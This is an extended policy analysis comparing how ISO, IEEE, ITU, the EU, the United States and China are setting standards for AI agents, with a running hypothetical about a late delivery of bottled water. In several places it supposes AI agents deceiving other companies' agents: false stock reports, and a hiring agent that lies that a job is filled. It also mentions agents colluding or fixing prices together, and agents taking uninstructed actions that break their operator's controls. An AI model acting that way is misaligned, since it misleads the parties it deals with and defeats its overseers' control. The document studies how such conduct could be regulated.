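| ISO 26983, agent trustworthiness | Proposal ballot from August 2026 | Blockchain committee | Management, judging by the title |
| IEEE P3931, descriptions and registries | Project approved March 2026 | AI Standards Committee | Format |
| IEEE P3945, industrial agents | Project approved February 2026 | Smart Manufacturing Standards Committee | Format |
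| IEEE P3945.3, agents in manufacturing | Project approved May 2026 | Smart Manufacturing Standards Committee | Management |
| IEEE P3971, scientific agents | Project approved March 2026 | AI Standards Committee | Format |
| IEEE P3709, agentic AI framework | Project approved September 2025 | AI Standards Committee | Mainly system design |
| IEEE P3777, benchmarks | Project approved December 2025 | AI Standards Committee | Testing |
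| ITU terms for agents | Under study, due in the third quarter of 2027 | China Telecom, China Unicom, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean research bodies | Terms |
| ITU agent communication network | Under study, due June 2028 | China Mobile, China Unicom, CICT and a Beijing university | Format |
| ITU focus group | Announced July 2026 | Reports to the ITU's security study group | Terms and identity |

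None of these published scopes contains a rule against breaking a promise. The ITU is also far removed from the people who build agents, since none of the backers of its two long-running projects started MCP or A2A. In July 2026, fifteen months after A2A's launch, ITU's *Proposal for initiating a new work item for a Technical Report* (2026) suggested a survey of existing agent protocols. The ITU does tell other standards bodies about its work. ITU's *LS/o on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026) notified the IETF and the mobile standards body 3GPP of a study on protocols for collaboration between agents.

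### What does formal status add?

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Suppose a country required every imported refrigerator that can order groceries to log its purchases in a local format. If ISO had a suitable standard for such logs, an exporting country could challenge the requirement.

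However, the agreement covers goods, and an agent that a foreign company provides over the internet is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's rules on services give international standards a weaker role. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the quorum it needs to hear new cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing.

The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it adopted six principles for developing international standards:

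- **Transparency:** outsiders can see proposals and drafts in time to comment.
- **Openness:** bodies from every WTO member can take part without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers or countries, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards meet real regulatory and market needs without distorting competition.
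- **Coherence:** organisations avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- **Development dimension:** poorer countries get help to take part.

The United States accepts any organisation that follows these principles, which can include IEEE and the IETF, but the EU's standardisation law recognises only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international bodies. The WTO's appeals judges applied the openness principle in 2012, when they refused to treat a "dolphin-safe" tuna label as an international standard because countries could join the scheme behind it only by invitation. MCP's maintainers might have trouble passing the same test because they choose their own successors.

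Formal standards also have an advantage in public procurement, because governments that have joined the WTO's procurement agreement must base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate ones exist. The agreement covers many services. Courts also look to published standards as evidence of reasonable care, though following one rarely decides a case.

The new ISO and IEC rules would make a repeat of the Hydrolevel affair harder, because one company's employee could not interpret a standard alone on official stationery. If a certifier urgently needs to know what a clause means, a group of experts has to agree on the answer, and ISO or IEC posts it publicly. The answer cannot add requirements.

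### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. Independent auditors, not ISO or IEC, issue certificates after reading the company's documents and checking that staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. Amazon Web Services obtained one in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

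Suppose the bottled-water supplier wants a certificate. It records the risk that its sales agent will misreport stock, puts a manager in charge of that risk, decides that the risk is acceptable and reviews the decision every year. An auditor could find all this in order. Even if the agent then told the retailer that the warehouse was empty when it held 1,500 cases, the supplier would probably keep its certificate.

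The standard requires companies to assess how their AI could affect individuals, groups and society, but a retailer that misses a promotion doesn't clearly belong in any of those categories. The retailer would learn even less from a certificate held by the agent's developer, because the supplier writes the agent's instructions. Certification might still raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat, because the standard's suggested controls include keeping event logs. However, companies can leave out a control if they justify doing so.

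A certificate for conduct would require testing the agent itself. An auditor could run 1,000 simulated negotiations and compare each statement the agent made about stock with the database it had read. The supplier would need a new test whenever the developer changed the agent's model, which may happen several times during the certificate's three-year term.

### Which rules can wait three years?

Developers will not wait that long for a message format. They will build on whatever works, as they did when TCP/IP overtook ISO's network protocols. A format that arrives three years late then has to displace software already in use.

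A definition of a broken promise can wait longer, because it does not depend on how this year's models work. A standard could specify when an agent's offer binds its principal, who may release an agent from a promise, and which records both sides must keep. A first edition can go unchanged for up to five years, and each later confirmation can extend it by up to twelve. Such long gaps between revisions would be a serious defect in MCP, but they help when thousands of supply contracts cite the text.

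National votes would also give such a definition a legitimacy that a consortium of American developers lacks, particularly in China. The bottling company would still have to pay to read it. ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs, whereas MCP, A2A, the IETF's RFCs and nearly all ITU Recommendations are free. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported making an amendment to its AI vocabulary free and approved a proposal for a handbook to help small firms use ISO/IEC 42001. A conduct standard should be free from the start, because a small supplier is unlikely to buy a document just to find out what its agent has agreed to.

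SC 42 could begin with a Technical Specification on promises about dates and quantities, which are the easiest to check. The project would need support from two-thirds of the committee's voting members and experts from at least five countries. Unless some of those experts came from the companies that build agents, the committee could easily approve requirements that no current model can meet.

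## Could European law give agent standards legal force?

Under European law, meeting a private standard can create a presumption that a product complies with the law. An ISO certificate does not create this presumption. But the presumption covers only duties already in the law, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains no general duty to deal honestly with another company's agent.

### From a law to a presumption

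Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only broad goals, called essential requirements, and left the technical details to standards. For example, the AI Act classes screening job applicants as a high-risk use, so an AI agent sold for that purpose must be robust. A standard can turn that requirement into a test, such as running the agent on a set of badly formatted CVs.

The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't draft or vote. CEN and CENELEC then open each draft to public comment, and their members normally hold a final vote.

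The European Commission checks the finished text of a standard before it takes effect. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission said that the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests must be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and products that meet the standard gain the presumption of conformity.

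### What would a developer gain?

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the developer follows the standard, an authority that thinks the screening agent breaks the law has to show that it does. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the agent complies.

*Article 40*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits this protection to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so a developer that follows a standard on logging still has to show that people can oversee the agent. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a listed standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its listing.

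The presumption doesn't settle private disputes either. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the seller of crushed rock used under a Dublin youth centre, where the floors and ceilings had cracked because the rock contained pyrite. The EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to the European standard for such rock did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the goods were of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, a water supplier whose sales agent met every listed standard could probably still owe a retailer damages for a false stock report.

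### Articles 40 and 41, and the code of practice

Article 40 of the AI Act applies the presumption to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment and credit scoring, as well as safety components in some regulated products. General-purpose models include the large language models that most agents run on.

The European Commission's *Article 41* allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, subject to a vote by the member states, if the standards bodies don't produce an adequate standard. The Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already listed or expected within a reasonable time.

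Common specifications carry the same presumption, and a developer that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it lists a harmonised standard on the same subject. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to adopt common specifications and might issue guidance instead. The Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) also encourages restraint when a standard is late because its subject is technically complex.

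General-purpose models have a separate code of practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and released in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. Part of it applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a developer should divide responsibility for such risks among its managers and staff.

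The Act originally let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. Lawmakers removed that power in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. The code could still include a rule on agents' conduct, but the Commission can no longer extend a code to the whole market this way.

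### Forty-one months for the first standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The Commission revised its request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a working paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates.

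Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a group on AI quality, blames the complexity of the subject, a short timetable and the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

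That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a faster procedure. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards could be available by the end of 2026. The two bodies also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus, which is the main reason to use such a committee.

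The first standard took effect in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had listed EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). JTC 21 was still working on the other standards.

Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. The Commission found that the standard's aim and its idea of risk differed too much from the Act's. The standard treats risk mainly as something that could affect an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a developer a presumption of conformity with the Act.

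The late standards also helped delay the law. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites the delayed standards as one reason. The change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

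This gives companies a questionable incentive to delay. In the war of attrition described earlier, a sponsor concedes sooner if it loses a lot by waiting. A developer that would rather not have the rules loses little from delay in JTC 21 and may gain another year without them. Nobody has shown that a company stalled the work for this reason, and Smith's explanations are plausible without it. Still, lawmakers who tie a conduct rule to a future standard should set a date when the rule applies even if the standard isn't finished.

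### Could a rule against lying enter this way?

The agents that reschedule the late delivery of bottled water are not high-risk systems, so the standards now being prepared would not apply to them. The agent that screens job applicants is a better test. Suppose it falsely tells an applicant's agent that the job has been filled.

Several of the Act's requirements touch on this exchange, but none clearly forbids the lie.

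| Requirement | What a standard could ask for | What would remain uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Tests for harm to applicants when the agent deals with other agents | Purely commercial losses, such as a retailer's missed promotion |
| Logging | A record of messages and promises | Whether the messages were true |
| Human oversight | A person who can stop or overrule the agent | A lie that this person approves |
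| Robustness and cybersecurity | Resistance to faulty messages and prompt injection | The agent's own deception |
| Systemic risk, for the most capable models | Tests for collusion or conflict between agents | Small, everyday cheating |

Article 15 of the Act requires robustness, and mentions errors that arise from a system's interaction with "other systems". This requirement protects an agent from its surroundings but does little to protect other agents from it. An agent that reliably says a job is filled whenever the employer tells it to is working as designed. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists the dangers that the high-risk requirements address. They include bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by third parties, but not deliberate deception of the other side in a negotiation.

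The risk management rules cover more, because they require developers to look for foreseeable threats to fundamental rights. If the employer's agent told this lie mainly to older applicants, that would be discrimination, and a standard could require developers to test for it. But the retailer that loses sales because of a false stock report has no such right at stake.

The code of practice comes closest to addressing conduct between agents. It lists tendencies to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems among the model traits that developers should consider. A signatory could reasonably respond by testing whether its own agents fix prices when run against one another. However, the code covers large-scale harm and doesn't set a standard for keeping ordinary promises. The Commission has begun to use its powers over these developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports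 that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents this autumn.

JTC 21 cannot fill the gap by itself. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none covers how agents should treat one another. Each listed standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to requirements in the Act. The committee could write a clause about keeping promises, but the Act has no requirement to match it to, so complying with the clause would not create a presumption of conformity.

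Lawmakers would have to add the duty first. They could, for example, forbid an agent that sells goods from stating a price, quantity or delivery date that contradicts the records it can read. A standard could then define the test for compliance. Because a language model may answer the same message differently each time, the standard would need to specify the number of simulated negotiations and the highest acceptable rate of false statements to make the test reproducible.

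Such a law would also supply *L*, the penalty that format bodies cannot impose. Fines for breaking most of the Act's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face lower limits. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office supervise most agents built by the developer of their underlying model. If another company builds an agent on that model, a national authority usually supervises it. Two similar sales agents could therefore have different supervisors, which makes a precise common test more valuable.

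### Private authors, public law

The *James Elliott* judgment also strengthened the case for free public access to harmonised standards. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard, although private bodies write it, forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The court ruled against the Commission because people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them.

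Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the same openness should apply while JTC 21 is drafting. It complained to the Ombudsman that outsiders cannot see the committee's minutes or find out who employs its experts. It wants the Commission to require disclosure of both, and to make consultants name the clients they represent.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate in the work. They pointed to the public comment stage, and to a website and newsletter that go beyond their usual practice. The Commission argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission lists the finished version, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It added that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude AI developers,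 whose expertise the committee needs.

Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them take part, but not to hide who they are. JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone. At present even the Commission cannot look this up, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The argument about legal effect is correct, but the public would still lack the evidence that would reveal capture. If a clause in a conduct standard suited one developer's agents, the finished text would not show who had proposed it. In the Hydrolevel case, it took four years to come out that a competitor had helped to draft the damaging letter.

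The question is still open in law. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She has since sided with the critics at least in part, asking the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations are not binding.

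### Would developers elsewhere follow?

The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Companies sometimes follow European rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, which legal scholars call the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, moved its new iPhones to the USB-C socket worldwide in 2023, after the EU made that socket compulsory for phones sold there.

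It is easier to vary an agent's honesty by region than a phone's charging socket. A developer could instruct its agents to report stock truthfully to European customers and let the supplier decide elsewhere. A requirement to keep shared records would probably spread beyond Europe more easily than an honesty rule. If European retailers had to keep a signed log of every promise, an American supplier that wanted their orders would need an agent that could sign the log, and it would have little reason to turn the feature off at home.

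Delay weakens this influence because developers elsewhere will have settled on their own practices before a European text appears. Lawmakers passed the Digital Omnibus in under eight months. If they moved as quickly on a duty of honesty proposed in January 2027, and the standard then took as long as EN 18286, the Commission would list the standard in early 2031. A standard limited to dates, quantities and prices might take less time, but JTC 21 would also have to finish its existing work.

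The code of practice is a faster option. The first edition took about ten months to write, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, though Meta refused. A revised edition could include a commitment to test agents against those of other developers and report how often the agents broke their promises. Developers could still decline to sign, but they would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way that they were managing the risks of their most capable models.

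## How are the United States and China setting agent standards?

The US government brings companies together and publishes voluntary guidance, while Chinese ministries direct companies to write national standards and plan to make some of them compulsory. Unlike Europe, neither country is setting agent standards through a general AI law. Both have started with agent identity, and neither has written a rule requiring one company's agent to be truthful to another's.

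### The American initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that without reliable agents and common interfaces, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three pillars: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent identity and security tests. For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines, and tries to keep the United States in the lead at international standards bodies. For open protocols, NIST looks for obstacles to interoperability, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source development and security. The research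 should help protocol designers and let buyers compare products.

Three days after the launch, officials explained their approach at a summit in India, on a panel with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. According to dig.watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CAISI's acting director said that brake lights are red everywhere because the industry agreed on red with NIST's help, not because a government ordered it. The example is poor because a federal safety standard requires red brake lights. Regulators based that standard largely on what engineers had already agreed, so the history better supports a mixed approach, in which companies agree on a rule and the state then makes it mandatory.

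A White House adviser on the same panel argued that voluntary standards also serve American interests. He said the internet's open protocols benefited the whole world and made Silicon Valley rich, while closed national networks never grew as large. American companies can sell more easily to builders in India and Kenya if those builders use the same agent protocols.

### What has NIST published?

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, is the most substantial document on agents dealing with other systems. It proposes a demonstration project built from existing standards. OAuth would control what an agent may access, SPIFFE would give the agent's software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM would let a company create, update and revoke that identity across its systems.

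In the paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action. The retailer faces this question when the supplier's agent offers 5% off. But the project will begin inside single enterprises, and they leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for a possible later stage. A new supplier's sales agent is external to the retailer, so the late delivery falls largely outside the first round of work.

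NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post on what the agency learned from the comments, says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Many people instead give an agent their own password. If the supplier's sales manager did that, the logs would show the manager making every offer, and nobody could later tell which ones the agent had made. The post also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading. When that happens, a manager's recorded approval of a discount is weak evidence that the manager agreed to it.

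One reader commented under the post that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The supplier's agent may have permission to read the stock database and still misreport what it finds.

In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software into a system. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on identity in October. That month NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. Its title and CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, use "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.

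The ten practices include keeping evidence, telling affected parties and notifying the government. They apply to significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break its operator's controls. They would not apply if a supplier told its agent to hide stock, because the agent would be following instructions.

The demonstration project has moved slowly. In November, nine months after the concept paper appeared, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported more than 600 formal responses to it but still described the project as "planned." Federal agencies also lacked a unified system for identifying agents as of August, according to a US intelligence official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

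### Do other American rules cover conduct between agents?

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those auditors could one day test whether a company's agents keep their promises to other agents, but the deadlines announced so far concern the companies' internal controls.

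Three states have gone further by passing binding laws on frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, with a deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

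California's law touches on lying agents because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft by false pretences if a person did it. But the risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a false report about 1,500 cases of water would cause.

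Older commercial law is more useful to the retailer. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. China's E-Commerce Law similarly binds a business to contracts its automated system makes. Courts in both countries can also give a remedy for fraud. So each country already has a penalty, *L*, for some of the worst conduct between agents, but the retailer mostly lacks the evidence to use it.

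### China's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission, and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a joint policy on agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the policy covers technical foundations and standards, safety, applications and the growth of the industry. It lists 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to public services.

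A summary of Caixin's analysis, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reports that the policy calls for faster work on national standards, including an Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). The policy also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and says the authorities are exploring a platform for registering agents.

It also sorts decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The supplier might let its agent change a delivery date alone, require a manager's authorisation for a discount, and let only a person end the supply contract. A standard form for exchanging these limits between the two companies' agents would fill one of the gaps in A2A, because the retailer would know which offers it could rely on.

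The policy also encourages industry self-regulation and credit ratings, with disciplinary action for "deceptive inducement", false advertising and concealing defects. A false stock report might count as deceptive inducement, but most of the policy's protections are for an agent's own users rather than the businesses it trades with. A policy document is also a weaker basis for punishment than a law or a mandatory standard.

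### The seven parts of GB/Z 185

The standards followed within weeks. At a press conference on 26 June, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) presented the series GB/Z 185-2026, *Artificial intelligence – Agent interconnection*. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the seven parts, which would apply to the late delivery roughly as follows:

1. The general architecture separates users, agents, identity services, connection services and outside tools. The connection services can route messages as well as help agents find each other.
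2. The part on identity codes gives the supplier's sales agent a code that belongs to no other agent.
3. Identity management covers the agent's registration, account and credentials. Both agents must prove their identities before they discuss the delivery.
4. The agent description states what the supplier's agent can do, and the supplier registers it and keeps it up to date. Under A2A, the supplier would publish an Agent Card on its own website.
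5. Agent discovery lets the retailer's agent look for another supplier if the first cannot deliver.
6. Agent interaction covers exchanges between two agents, among a group, or a mixture of both. A group could include the haulier's agent.
7. Tool use covers how an agent calls on outside software, such as the stock database, which is the job MCP does elsewhere.

These documents introduce a protocol called AIP, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. AIP covers more than either of the American protocols, MCP and A2A, because it combines much of what they do with a system of registered identities. MIIT acknowledges both foreign protocols but says they have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs.

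The series is labelled GB/Z, which China uses for guidance documents, so no company has to follow it yet. Mandatory national standards are labelled GB, and recommended ones GB/T. SESEC reports that SAC plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them and sent in enough feedback. Standards on auditing agents and on trade between agents are to come next, and SAC has not made clear whether those will be mandatory.

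China is preparing a separate mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. It is the first one named in SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which orders committees to draft or revise 29 mandatory standards.

### How much of the Chinese system is in use?

MIIT says that more than 70 enterprises helped to write the series under the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts 30-odd companies, universities and other organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. The larger figure may include everyone consulted, and the smaller one only the listed drafters. Ma also reports that 27 organisations became the first to pilot AIP in December 2025.

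The best evidence of deployment is the number of identity codes issued to agents. At an event in Beijing in July, organisers issued the first batch of more than 2,000 codes to agents in important industries, according to a state television report carried in Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The report describes the standards as the world's first systematic set for connecting agents. It adds that an English translation is already public, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that China will promote the standards in South-East Asia.

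Chinese officials were more cautious at a conference that same month. In *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (Zhu, 2026), a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says the technology, standards and business models for the internet of agents are still at an early, exploratory stage. An official from an MIIT advisory committee says that standards for identifiers and protocols are not yet unified, although the national series had just come out. Two thousand codes show that the registration process works, but not how many of those agents use the codes to deal with another company's agent, which is what the retailer would want to know.

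### The late delivery in two countries

Suppose the retailer and the supplier are both American and follow NIST's advice. The supplier gives its sales agent an identity from its own registry and short-lived credentials that allow it to discuss only this order. In China, under the new series, the supplier would instead apply to a registration service provider, which checks the agent, opens an account, allocates a code and issues credentials.

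| | Following NIST's guidance | Following GB/Z 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the agent's identity? | The supplier, or an identity company it hires | A registration service provider |
| Who can trace an action to the agent? | The supplier, from its own logs; the retailer, as far as its records go | The provider can match the code to an account; the companies' records show what the agent did |
| Who can revoke access? | The supplier can cancel the identity, and the retailer can block the agent from its own systems | The provider can suspend or revoke the identity |

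The Chinese code adds little when the American retailer has a contract with its supplier, because the retailer knows which company to complain to if the 1,000 cases don't arrive on Thursday. The code matters more when the retailer's agent has found a new supplier online that morning. The American agent would have to rely on whatever identity the supplier offered, while the Chinese agent could check the supplier's code against a registration that someone else had verified.

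Neither system would reveal that the warehouse held 1,500 cases. Registered identity makes it easier to punish a cheat once the retailer has proof, but does little to help the retailer get that proof.

However, it could make the punishment much heavier. Honest trade earns each side 3 a week in the disclosure game, so a supplier that couldn't trade any other way would lose 12 if its agent lost its code for four weeks. With that penalty, cheating an honest partner becomes unprofitable once one cheat in six is caught, compared with two in three under a contract that awards damages of 3. But the provider would also suspend some honest suppliers by mistake. If it did so after one deal in twenty, they would lose 0.6 per deal on average, a fifth of what honest trade earns them. MIIT's explanation allows for suspension, reactivation and revocation, but doesn't give the grounds for them, describe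 an appeal or list lying to another agent as an offence.

The two approaches also differ on what counts as one agent. A business might start a new copy of its sales agent for each order and shut it down an hour later. NIST's preference for short-lived credentials suits this practice. China's rule of one code per agent is simple if the copies count as one agent, but if each copy needs its own code, a supplier with 300 orders a day would need 300 new registrations every day.

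### Legitimacy, speed and capture

The bottling company can comment on NIST's drafts by email, as hundreds of others did, and can ignore the result. China's drafters worked under a ministry's guidance, and a small company outside the group had a less obvious way to influence them. In its notice, SAC does tell the committees writing mandatory standards to seek opinions widely. That consultation will matter a great deal because a company can't opt out of a compulsory identity code it dislikes. A state that can switch off any registered agent could do so for political reasons, which is a serious objection to giving officials control of tracing and revocation without an independent appeal.

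China moved faster than its reputation for bureaucracy might suggest. Ma writes that more than 80 organisations called for shared agent protocols at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The catalogue entry for *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May 2026, ten months later. A2A took slightly longer to go from launch to version 1.0. SAC chose guidance documents because they let it publish early and build a consensus before anyone has to comply. NIST has been slower, but the delay matters less for the United States because American companies already had MCP and A2A in use before the initiative began.

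Both processes give large companies plenty of opportunity to shape the rules. An executive at Inspur, a Chinese software and computer company, told Ma that the company had turned its own experience into clauses of the standard, and Inspur is also one of the organisations piloting it. Companies that write a standard and then test it are unlikely to report that it favours them. In the United States the same risk lies mainly in the consortia, because NIST leaves industry to write the protocols.

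Both governments also have their own interests. In its launch notice, NIST refers to American "dominance". Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, just over two weeks before China published its policy. A supplier in a third country might reasonably wonder whether either government would change a standard that helped its own companies and harmed everyone else.

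### Where a mandate stops

China could require every agent that does business there to carry a registered code, and SESEC warns European companies to prepare for this. An American water supplier that wanted Chinese customers would then have to register its agent. If the agent lied to a retailer in Shanghai, the provider could revoke the code and shut the agent out of the Chinese market. But the provider could do nothing about the agent's dealings in Chicago, and a Chinese court would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in China.

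Voluntary standards can spread further, because a foreign government can adopt them without accepting anyone's authority. One of NIST's encryption standards spread this way. In 1997 NIST invited cipher designs from anywhere in the world, and in 2000 it chose one by two Belgian cryptographers. American federal agencies had to use approved ciphers, but companies in most other countries adopted this one by choice. Outsiders could study every candidate and publicly try to break it, so they didn't have to trust NIST's motives.

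A message format or an identity credential could spread in the same way, though China has its own cipher and agent protocol, and the two countries' systems may still diverge. Good conduct is harder to spread by example, because an honest supplier can lose orders to dishonest competitors.

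## Will agent standards split by bloc, or can an international agreement join them?

Chinese and American agents will probably be able to exchange messages, because many companies in both countries already use the same formats and software can translate between formats that differ. Identity systems are more likely to split, because each government has to decide which sources to trust about who owns an agent. Conduct rules could split too, but neither country has written many yet. No existing international agreement settles these questions, although a narrow new one could help with identity.

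### A late delivery across the border

Suppose the retailer is an American chain with a shop in Shenzhen, and the bottling company is in the same province. The retailer's purchasing agent runs in Chicago and uses A2A. The supplier's sales agent has a Chinese identity code and uses AIP, the protocol in China's new series of national standards. The bottling line breaks down on Friday.

A gateway, a program that converts messages between two systems, can handle the difference in format. The retailer's agent sends an A2A message requesting a new delivery date. The gateway copies the request and the order number into the fields that AIP uses and sends them on. If the supplier's agent sends back a question about whether a split shipment is acceptable, the gateway sets the A2A task to "input required". Some details may have no equivalent in the other format, but programmers have to solve that problem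 only once. A single gateway can then serve thousands of companies without any agreement between the two governments.

Identity is harder to carry across. A digital signature covers the exact text of a message, so the supplier's signature no longer matches once the gateway has rewritten the message. The gateway could sign the new version, but the retailer would then have to trust the gateway's operator instead of the supplier. The gateway could also attach the original message so the retailer's agent can check the supplier's signature. The retailer would still have to decide whether to trust the Chinese registration service that linked the signature to the bottling company, a decision that better software can't make easier.

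Conduct is even harder to handle, because the gateway can translate "1,000 cases on Thursday" perfectly and the lorry may still not come. The gateway's operator could promise to pay the retailer if that happened, but it would then be acting as an insurer. Banks already sell such guarantees in foreign trade, though few companies would buy one for an order as small as 2,000 cases of water.

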